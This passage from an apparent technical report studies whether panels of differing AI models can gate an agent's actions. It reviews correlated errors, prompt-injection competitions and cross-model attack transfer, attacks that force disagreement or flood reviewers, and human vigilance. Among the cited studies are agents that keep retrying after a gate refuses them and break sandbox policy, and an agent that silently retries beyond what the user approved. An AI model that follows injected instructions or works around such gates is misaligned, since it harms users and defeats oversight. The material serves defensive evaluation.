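Using different models instead of repeating one reduced the correlation between errors on every test. The evidence that using different model families reduces it further is weak. Liu bases this claim on averages, but on three of the five tests, the models from different families had slightly more strongly correlated errors than the Qwen models. The lower average for different families comes from MATH-500 and from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems.

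Running one model more times didn't make up for the lack of different models. On AIME 2024, a vote among 32 answers from one model was right on 43% of problems, while a vote among four different models was right on 70%. Differences in the models' ability could explain part of this gap, so Liu also compared panels of equal average accuracy. In that comparison, using different models raised the vote's accuracy by 13 to 17 points on AIME 2024, but made little difference on AIME 2025 or GPQA.

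In the same comparison, however, agreement among repeated runs of one model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on AIME 2024, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher than agreement among different models. A possible reason is that AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even one model's wrong answers tend to differ. In Althoubi's tests, two wrong AIME answers from the same model matched 10% to 26% of the time, compared with 61% to 77% on GPQA. Repeated runs can therefore be a good check when a model's wrong answers vary, but a poor one when it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

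Liu also tested agreement among four models on 164 programming problems, counting two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. All four models agreed on 147 problems, and 95% of those programs passed the final tests. On the other 17 problems, the most common version passed 53% of the time. Agreement predicted whether the chosen program would pass with an AUROC of 0.75. Based on these pass rates, a gate that blocked every disagreement would have stopped only a tenth of the problems, but it would have missed about seven of the roughly 15 failures.

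Disagreement between two models can also show when to consult more models. In another of Liu's tests, two models answered each problem, and two others joined only if the first two differed. On MATH-500 this happened on 11% of problems, and the result was as accurate as asking all four every time. On GPQA the extra models joined on 70% of problems.

*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) compared a panel of five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, each with a different role, with a mixed panel in which Llama-3.1-8B replaced two of the copies. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the mixed panel disagreed on 49% of questions, compared with 54% for the Qwen-only panel. But its disagreements were more informative, and the AUROC of a simple vote count rose from 0.80 to 0.88. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the AUROC rose only from 0.65 to 0.68. Because the two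 panels also differed in which questions they got wrong, these figures don't isolate the effect of mixing models.

Disagreements can also differ in quality. Jiang had a model read the panel's reasoning and score it on features such as whether both sides used the same evidence, how strong the minority's argument was, and where their reasoning diverged. A simple statistical model combined these scores with the vote count. Across four tests, this raised the average AUROC for single-model panels from 0.77 to 0.80. It also helped the mixed panel on both tests, though by only 0.01 on StrategyQA. A gate could use such scores to decide which stopped actions a person should see first. The scores don't help much when all five agree, because they describe disagreements.

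### Confident errors that models share

A second model is most useful if it doesn't share the errors that the first model repeats across runs. Tan and colleagues found some evidence that models differ in these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A gate that compares the two models' answers would therefore miss roughly 9.6% of Qwen's self-consistent errors at minimum. It could miss more, because Llama may have given the same wrong answer in some of its runs on the other questions, and a gate that queries it once would sometimes get that answer.

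*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports less encouraging results. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same option. The rates expected by chance account for each model's preference for particular answer letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
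| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The errors were also confident, since both models in a pair usually repeated their wrong answers in most runs. All four models got the same six questions wrong, though some of those questions may have faulty answer keys.

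The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues count all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model got right, while the audit's percentages cover only questions both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 is wrong on about half of GPQA, so roughly a quarter to two fifths of its errors on the 46 questions matched those of a given Claude model. That is still well above 9.6%, but Tan and colleagues' questions were easier and were not multiple-choice, and both differences should reduce the overlap.

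Zhang and colleagues also found that newer models' errors overlap. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, and both were consistently wrong on 159 of those. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45. Because the same question can appear several times in different wordings, a few difficult questions may account for much of the excess. A disagreement gate would miss only the cases in which the two wrong answers also matched. Still, the population-wide studies also found shared errors, so a second lab's model won't necessarily expose an error that the first model repeats.

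### What agreement and disagreement show

The table uses the studies above to compare how often answers were wrong when a panel agreed and when it disagreed. Repeated runs of one model also count as a panel. For the finance questions and GPT-4.1, "agreed" means a consistency or agreement score of at least 80%. Some figures in the last column are calculated from the other results.

| Panel and test | Wrong overall | Wrong when the panel agreed | Wrong when it differed |
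|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, MATH-500 (Liu) | 4% | 0.5% | 27% |
| Four models, programming (Liu) | 9% | 5% | 47% |
| One model, varied finance questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 9% | 6% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 run three times (Mehta) | 19% | 12% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 run 50 times, GPQA (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) | 52% | 48% | 65% |
| Four models, GPQA (Liu) | 63% | 23% | 69% |

Agreement between models is evidence that an answer is right, but how strong that evidence is varies widely. Agreement cut the error rate about ninefold on MATH-500 but hardly at all for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, so a figure from one task is a poor guide to another. Agreement also doesn't confirm an assumption that all the models took from the same source, such as what the name `/backups/active/` means.

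Disagreement is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the agent is wrong. In four of the six rows, most of the answers the panel disagreed on were right. Disagreement about actions is even weaker evidence of an error, because both actions may be acceptable.

How strongly disagreement indicates an error also depends on how reliable the agent is. In Mehta's test, requiring three runs of Claude to agree let through 41% of a single run's errors and stopped 33% of its right answers. Suppose the same rates held for an agent that is wrong on only 1% of its actions. About 1.8% of the stopped actions would be wrong, nearly three times the rate of about 0.6% among those let through, but about 98 of every 100 alarms would still be false.

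## Attackers and shared inputs

The error rates given so far apply to accidental failures. If the models in a panel fail together on one input in 100,000, ordinary work will rarely produce that input, but an attacker can search for it by testing candidates on the same commercial models. A run of 3,000 trials without a shared failure supports a claim about the shared failure rate only if future inputs resemble those in the trials, and an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that differ from them.

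*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held that year, which gives an idea of how quickly such searches succeed. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules, and succeeded over 62,000 times. The organizers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten.

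### How one document reaches every model

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a database record. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attack is possible because current models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Agents also read untrusted text as a normal part of their work.

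Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a log file on the backup volume. When the agent opens the log to investigate the storage alert, the instruction becomes part of the task's history. The gate then replays that history to the other models on the panel, so they all read the instruction before proposing anything. This shared exposure follows from He and Yu's rule that all reviewers must judge the same evidence.

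The text can also reach reviewers indirectly. An agent that has followed the injected instruction may repeat the attacker's argument in the explanation that reviewers read. An agent may also save the text in its long-term memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a document found in a routine web search could influence an unrelated session weeks later. The panel would then see the text as a fact the agent remembered, without the suspicious file it came from.

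*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists the ways two AI systems can depend on the same things. Using a model from a different company changes the training procedure and part of the model's ancestry, but if the systems share tools and context, a prompt injection can still affect all of them.

Injection also makes joint failures harder to catch. An attacker gives every model the same instruction, so the chance *s* that two wrong actions match is close to 1. Voting has this weakness too. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that once an attacker has steered most voters to the same target, the vote selects it.

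### Attacks that work on several models

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a later competition that covered only instructions hidden in outside data. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Counting the action alone, which is what a gate has to stop, gives higher rates, such as about 16% of attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

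The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, skipping scenarios with images for models that can't process images. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model usually worked on other models too. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5. An attacker trying to get past a whole panel would therefore do best to start with its most resistant model.

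These rates do concern the same attack text on different models, but Dziemian and colleagues report them only for pairs, so they don't show how often one attack works on three models. They may also overstate how often an attack would get past a gate. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would raise the transfer rates. An attack also didn't always work again on the model it had first worked on, and a gate fails only if the attack works on every model on the same occasion.

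A resistant model such as Opus 4.5 can also strengthen a panel that must agree unanimously, because an attack has to beat every model on it. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, though some attacks in the other 24 may have triggered the harmful action without hiding it. Gray Swan has held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so rates for newer models may differ.

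*It's a TRAP!* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more useful data for evaluating a gate. It tested six models on the same 630 injections, placed in copies of six popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site, so two agents hijacked by the same injection would propose the same click. GPT-5 fell for 80 of the injections. The table, calculated from the published transfer percentages, shows what would have happened if a second model had checked GPT-5's clicks by proposing its own.

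| Second model | Hijacks of GPT-5 that the gate stops | Hijacks of GPT-5 that get through | Injections that hijack only the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8 | 72 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 63 | 129 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 65 | 106 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 71 | 202 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 | 59 | 45 |

Claude would have stopped only a tenth of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5. Of the 630 injections, 72 (11.4%) succeeded against both models, compared with the 2.6% expected if their failures had been independent. The correlation between their failures was 0.66. GPT-OSS-120B, made by the same company as GPT-5, would have stopped more attacks than Claude. Llama would have stopped the most, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so it would have been a poor check on anything else.

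The same counts give a minimum for how many injections succeed against every model in a larger panel. Of the 80 injections that succeeded against GPT-5, eight failed against Claude and nine against DeepSeek, so at least 63 succeeded against all three. That is 10% of all the injections, compared with about 1% expected if the models failed independently. By the same reasoning, at least ten succeeded against all six models, compared with an expected 0.1.

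Part of the overlap arises because some injections are harder to resist, but the gate misses them whatever the cause. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5 and 113 of the 128 against Claude. The models date from 2025. The injections were a fixed set, and an attacker who tuned them to a particular panel could succeed more often.

Some attacks developed against one model transfer poorly to other model families. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program searched for strings of text that would hijack the small model Qwen3-4B. The strings worked 25% to 36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A panel drawn from several model families should therefore stop most attacks that exploit one family's quirks. It offers much less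 protection against attacks written as plain-language instructions, because these exploit the models' shared ability to follow instructions.

Panels that review a shared proposal face a similar problem. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested injections meant to change an AI judge's score or verdict. The strongest attack worked 43% to 74% of the time on single models, 27% on mixed committees of five, and 19% on committees of seven. Mixed committees also resisted attacks better than committees of similar models. The models are old, and some are very small. The paper names only five models, so the make-up of the seven-member committees is unclear. The committees decided by majority, and a rule that required unanimous approval would be harder to beat.

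### Two models that each resist 90% of attacks

Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on each of two models, A and B. Some recent models have rates close to this. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.9% for GLM-5, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Those studies don't report how often the same attack succeeds on both models, which determines how much a second model adds. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 attacks on a gate in which A is the agent and B checks A's actions.

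| Result | If successes are independent | If half the attacks that beat A also beat B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hijacked, harmful action runs | 10 | 50 |
| Only A hijacked, gate stops the harmful action | 90 | 50 |
| Only B hijacked, gate stops a good action | 90 | 50 |
| Neither hijacked | 810 | 850 |

The joint rate is 1% in the first case and 5% in the second. With the 90% overlap between GPT-5 and Claude, it would be 9%, and the second model would make little difference.

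An attacker can also make many attempts. If each of 20 attempts has the same chance of success, at least one succeeds 88% of the time against A alone. With the gate, that falls to 18% if success against one model is independent of success against the other, and to 64% if half of the attacks that beat A also beat the other model. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout their competition, so their attackers didn't run out of ideas.

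Unlike a single agent, though, the gate gives a warning when an attack hijacks only one model. Suppose the operator investigates the first alarm and shuts the attacker out. If attacks succeed against each model independently, 190 of the 1,000 hijack at least one model and only ten hijack both, so the attacker has about a 5% chance of getting through before the first alarm. If half the successes overlap, the chance is 50 in 150, or one in three. For GPT-5 and Claude in the website test, it would be 72 in 136, or 53%. An attacker who practises on private accounts with the same models can avoid giving any warning if the practice setup is close enough to the real one.

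### Variety that defeats an attack by construction

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes systems built so that no attack of a certain kind can succeed on every copy of a program at once. The team, which included John Knight of the launch interceptor experiment, generated the differences between copies automatically instead of relying on separate programmers.

Their system runs two variants of one program on the same input. In one design, the variants use separate ranges of memory addresses, so any address valid in one is invalid in the other. Normal inputs never refer to an address directly, so both variants handle them the same way. An attack that relies on a fixed address can work on at most one variant. In the other, it causes an illegal memory access, which the operating system detects. A monitor compares the variants whenever they make a system call, so it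 can stop the attack before any outside data is changed.

The argument requires that the variants stay in equivalent states on normal inputs. It also requires that any input in the chosen class that compromises one variant makes another behave in a way the monitor can detect. If both hold, knowing exactly how the system works doesn't help the attacker. By contrast, earlier defences that scrambled a program's memory layout depended on keeping the layout secret.

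Variation protects only against the class of attack it targets. Attacks that corrupt data needed a different variation, which Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues developed in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*. *dMVX* (2020) notes that some modern attacks get past such systems because variants running on a single type of computer differ too little, and that running them on different hardware makes these attacks much harder.

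A panel of language models has no comparable guarantee. Cox and colleagues could prove that an address was invalid in one variant, but nobody can prove that an English sentence will persuade Claude and have no effect on GPT. The models are useful because they can all interpret the same sentence. The nearest equivalent is to keep the sentence from reaching at least one of the models.

### Keeping the text away from some models

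A gate could let one model read everything and give another only the user's request and the proposed action in fixed fields. An instruction in the log file could then not reach the second model directly. This follows a principle proposed in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) that untrusted text should never be able to trigger a consequential action.

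The drawback is that the second model has much less information. If it receives only a request to keep disk use below 80% and a proposal to delete /backups/active/, it can't check what the directory contains. It may approve the deletion because it fits the request, or it may reject every deletion. This kind of review works best when the request alone is enough to judge the action. If a user asks for a summary of new emails and the agent proposes to forward one to a stranger, the second model needs no other information to reject the proposal.

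Fixed fields can also carry an attack, because attackers often control file names and the text of messages that the agent wants to send. Software can replace such values with labels, so the reviewer sees a request to delete FILE_1 instead of the file's real name. In a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the dual LLM pattern, one model plans with labels like these, a second model without tools processes the untrusted text, and ordinary software fills in the real values when it runs the action. But a reviewer who sees only FILE_1 can't tell a harmless file from the last restore point.

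Another approach is to settle on a plan before any model reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager. The assistant commits to two steps, reading the calendar and writing to that address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says. A gate could have the panel compare plans at this stage, before an attack has reached any model, and then use software to block every departure from the agreed plan. This suits the schedule task better than the backup volume, where the agent has to look at the files before choosing which to delete.

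When the panel needs facts from untrusted documents, separate models can read one document each and return only a yes, a no or a number. If a user asks an agent to collect invoices, for example, one model per file can answer whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file may mislead the model that reads it, but it can't influence the reading of any other file. On the backup volume, a model could report whether a directory holds current restore points. The attacker could still make that one answer false, and if the whole panel relied on it, every model would reason correctly from it and approve the same wrong deletion. Such facts should come from the backup system's own records wherever possible.

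### A checker that isn't a language model

Ordinary software doesn't follow instructions written in a log file. For example, a rule that blocks the deletion of a restore point unless the backup system confirms that a second copy exists will give the same result whatever the log contains. Adding another language model to look for injections is a weaker defense. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the attacker then has to deceive both models, which is harder but not impossible.

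Ghanem argues that fixed checks and formal proofs can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Someone has to foresee the harmful action and describe it in a form that software can test. The competition scenarios show why that is difficult. In one, a user asked for urgent emails, and the injection contained an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking an email as read is normally harmless, and a rule that banned it would make the agent useless for sorting mail.

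Fixed rules therefore suit actions with clear and serious consequences, such as deletions, payments and permission changes, and a panel can help with the rest. Operators can also test how the panel responds to attacks, and Ghanem suggests doing this by planting harmless instructions in the material the systems read. Counting how many members follow each instruction would measure the joint rate directly, though only for the attacks the operator thought to try.

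### Forcing the panel to disagree

An attacker may want to stop an agent, for example to delay a security update or prevent a backup. If the gate requires unanimity, this is much easier than getting a harmful action through, because changing one model's answer is enough to block the agent. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of hijacking each of three models, independently. It hijacks all three, and so gets the harmful action through, 0.1% of the time, but it hijacks one or two, and so stops the agent, 27% of the time. With a majority vote, the harmful action would run 2.8% of the time, but hijacking only one model would not change the outcome.

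*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related condition for votes. An attacker can't change the result if more than half of the models give the same verdict on every version of the input the attacker could produce. If the models must approve an action unanimously, one model that always rejects a harmful action is enough to block it, but an attacker can also stop a harmless action by getting any one model to reject it. The most resistant model therefore limits how many attacks get through, and the least resistant one largely determines how easily an attacker can halt the agent's work.

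This exchange would have been a poor one in the website test. Using DeepSeek-R1 to check GPT-5 would have stopped nine hijacks, but it would also have blocked GPT-5 in 202 other cases where the injection hijacked only DeepSeek and GPT-5 was behaving properly. A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict whether it will resist injections. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that injections compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs but the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%.

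In *LLMs: You Can't Please Them All*, a contest on the data science site Kaggle, entrants tried to make AI judges disagree by writing short essays that the judges would score as differently as possible. Maloyan and Namiot analysed the contest and found that most of the successful entries they examined contained direct instructions to the judges. Similar instructions could also change one reviewer's verdict on an agent's action.

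Cox and colleagues accepted this trade, counting it as a success if their system turned an attack that could steal or corrupt data into one that, at worst, shut the service down. The same trade makes sense for a gate only where stopping the agent is safe.

Their monitor also restarts the variants from a state known to be sound, which suggests a way for a gate to recover. The gate could return every model to the history before the latest untrusted document and query them again without it. If the disagreement disappears, the document becomes suspect and the agent can continue. But if the task depends on the document's contents, the agent still has to wait for a person, so the attacker succeeds in delaying it.

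## Thresholds, false alarms and the people who review them

When the models on the panel disagree about an action, the best response depends on why they disagree, whether the task can wait and whether the action is reversible.

| Response | When it makes sense | On the backup volume |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more information | A read-only step could supply a missing fact | Open the README, or look up which restore points exist |
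| Take a reversible alternative | Another action does the same job and someone can undo it | Move the directory to another volume for 30 days |
| Call a stronger model | The facts are all there, but the models reason differently from them | Have it work out which files the retention policy protects |
| Block the action | The task can go on without it, or stopping is safe | Leave /backups/active/ alone and free space elsewhere |
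| Ask a person | The decision needs permission, or knowledge nobody wrote down | Ask whether the company still relies on these restore points |

A lookup takes little effort and may settle the question before a person has to review it. A reversible alternative must also accomplish the task. Moving the backups to a trash folder on the same volume, for example, would be easy to undo but would free no space.

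A gate that blocks an action should tell the agent why. In tests of a rule-based check, *LEANGUARD* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions when it was refused without a reason. Across all the models tested, giving the reason cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also raised the share of refused actions that the agent later got through by meeting the missing requirement, from 5.5% to 9.1%. A disagreement gate can give only a less useful reason, because it can report what the models differ about but not which requirement the action fails.

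An agent may ask a person for permission or for a fact, and *DelegationBench* shows why the two need different answers. When an agent stopped to ask something, software replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then took the action in 117 of 120 cases where it had simply asked for permission, but in only 65% of cases where it had offered an alternative and 33% where it had asked about timing. An alarm with only "approve" and "reject" buttons would therefore often leave the agent without the answer it needs.

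### Retrying until the models agree

A gate could also query the models again until they agree, but this gives them more chances to make the same mistake. Suppose the models agree on a certain harmful action 30% of the time. If repeated queries are independent, the chance that they agree at least once in five tries is 83%.

Retrying also selects for the cases in which agreement means least. Let α be the share of an agent's proposals that are right, and ε the share of wrong proposals that pass the check. If every right proposal passes, the share of passed proposals that are wrong is

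(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If the check passes every correct action and a fraction ε = 10% of wrong ones, the chance that a passed action is wrong is about 1% on an easy case, where the agent is right 90% of the time, and 47% on a hard case, where it is right 10% of the time. Easy cases nearly always pass at the first attempt, so a pass that took many attempts probably comes from a hard case.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. Human experts re-marked answers that an automatic checker had accepted and judged 28% wrong where the first accepted answer took two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same trend in programs that passed their tests but had hidden bugs, though it was much steeper for some models than others.

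An agent can itself retry after a refusal. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent in a sandbox where a second model scored the risk of each command and a gate refused those above a threshold. Without the gate, the agent broke the sandbox's safety policy in 34% of runs. A lenient gate cut this to 29% and a strict one to 16.5%. In both cases, the agent could continue after a refusal. If every refusal had ended the run, the figures would have been about 24% and 10%, but ending a run also stops the harmless work in it.

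People can find this persistence hard to supervise. After refusing several requests, one software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it was still within the intended limit.

A limit on retries helps only if reaching it stops the agent. The gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) allows two revisions of an action that changes data, then lets the third proposal run unchecked. This keeps the agent working, but it is the wrong default for deleting restore points. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safer limit for a coding agent. If the classifier that reviews the agent's actions refuses three in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls a person, or ends the process if nobody is there.

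Asking the panel again is reasonable when something relevant has changed, such as when the models have now read the README. The gate should then treat the proposal as a new action, and a person's earlier approval shouldn't carry over. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an airline agent that silently retried a booking after the first call failed, and warns that such retries can drift far from what the user approved.

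### How many alarms are real

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The panel differs on 70% of the harmful actions and on 5% of the harmless ones, where several good actions are often possible. The gate then raises

0.70 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 507

alarms a day. Only seven of them, or 1.4%, are real, and three harmful actions run anyway. At two minutes each, the reviews take 17 hours. Each harmful action found costs about 72 reviews, so reviewing the alarms pays only if an average harm costs more than that.

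Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the proportion of alarms that are real. Even if the panel disagreed on all ten harmful actions, only 2% of alarms would be real. Halving the panel's disagreement on harmless actions helps more, reducing the number of reviews per harmful action found to 37.

Restricting the gate to irreversible actions has a much larger effect, because few actions appear to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the gate would check 80 of the 10,000 actions.

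| What the gate checks | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Share real | Reviews per harmful action found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 actions | 507 | 7 | 1.4% | 72 |
| 80 irreversible actions, including all 10 harmful ones | 10.5 | 7 | 67% | 1.5 |
| The same 80, with 20% harmless disagreement | 21 | 7 | 33% | 3 |
| 80 irreversible actions, including 5 of the 10 harmful ones | 7.3 | 3.5 | 48% | 2.1 |

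In the last row, five harmful but reversible actions go unchecked. Extending the gate to all the reversible actions would find 3.5 of them, with about 143 reviews for each one found. That much reviewing is rarely worthwhile for damage that someone can undo, provided someone notices it in time.

The saving also depends on recognizing which actions are irreversible. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 use tools' names, descriptions and input formats to sort them by their consequences, such as deleting something or spending money. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the sorting let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped.

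### Setting the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when to escalate. Let p be the chance that an action is right. Running it unreviewed costs, on average, (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Escalating it costs one review. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. If a review costs $5 and losing the restore points costs $50,000, the threshold is 99.99%, and the agent should escalate unless it is almost certain to be right.

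Of the 10,000 actions, 98.6% of those that raise an alarm are harmless, so under the rule, reviewing them is worthwhile only if preventing one harm is worth more than 72 reviews. The panel agrees on 9,493 actions, three of which are harmful, so reviewing those is worthwhile only if preventing one harm is worth more than about 3,160 reviews. The gate is useful between these two figures. Below 72, no action is worth reviewing, and above 3,160, every action is, so the gate saves no work.

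If the models' disagreement comes as a score, the operator should lower the alarm threshold only as long as the additional alarms are worth reviewing. The operator has to judge this for each extra alarm rather than for the average alarm, and count the delay to the agent's work as part of the burden of a review. This rule assumes that the reviewer is always right.

Anthropic's classifier reduced false alarms by checking each alarm more carefully, but it also missed more harmful actions. Its fast first stage stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. In the second stage, the same model reasoned at length about each action the first had stopped, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. On the 10,000 actions, the second stage would remove about 810 alarms and let one more harmful action run, so it is worth using unless letting that action run is worse than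 doing about 780 reviews. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the 780 figure is rough.

### Models with different thresholds

Models sometimes disagree only because one acts more readily than another. To measure this, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict people's decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. For each case, they told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. A model's implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

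These thresholds differed widely, even within a family. The threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. In the GPT-5 family, the larger model had the lower threshold, with 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. If both GPT-5 models made the same prediction and the stated accuracy was 75%, GPT-5-mini would usually act on it and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate.

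The gate can separate differences in caution from disagreements over the facts by prompting each model for the facts, such as what the directory contains, as well as for a decision. Software can then apply one threshold to every model's answer. The models' measured record on similar actions is a better source for p than their own estimates of their accuracy, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition they tested.

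Telling the models how much worse an error is than escalating brings them closer to the right threshold, especially if they can reason first. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-loss choice in 62% of cases by default, in 64% when told that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and in 79% when it also reasoned at length. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 65%, 76% and 87%. A written rule may work better still. In *DelegationBench*, three models from different developers were right 97% to 100% of the time when a policy spelled out when to ask, though the cases were simple.

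### How carefully people review

The 72-review figure is correct only if a person recognizes every harmful action that raises an alarm. But only 1.4% of alarms are real, so a reviewer who approves every action without reading it is right 98.6% of the time and gets little warning that anything is wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they examine a plan more closely than a single command, though a plan also contains more to object to.

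Anthropic also tested vigilance directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no work of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. The study also didn't vary how many requests were dangerous, so either tiredness or the long run of harmless requests could explain the decline.

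If reviewers did no better on the gate's alarms, they would stop about one of the seven harmful actions a day. The number of reviews per harm prevented would rise from 72 to about 530, and to about 1,450 at the 5% rate.

Raising the share of alarms that are real may not be enough to make people careful. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. In another group, a model approved eight of the other 11 actions, and people reviewed only the remaining ten. This raised the share of requests that people should have refused from 39% to 70%, yet they approved 46% of the seven excessive actions. Some of these actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, but more than a third of people in each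 group also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Many users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, such as one to run `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't show what the script does. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it.

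Confining an agent to a sandbox removes many approval requests without requiring more attention from people. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. Simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) suggest that reducing requests helps only if the ones that remain are the ones that matter. In the simulations, flooding the approver with requests got an attacker's action approved every time when requests were unlimited, and 45% to 60% of the time when they were limited. An attacker who can make a panel of models disagree could also use the disagreements to create such a flood.

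### Showing reviewers the models' reasons

A gate can show a reviewer each model's reasons as well as the competing proposals. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 participants to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, then read advice and reasons from one, three or five AI advisers and decide again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People relied too much on advice when the advisers largely agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement left people confused and worse at judging which advice to follow.

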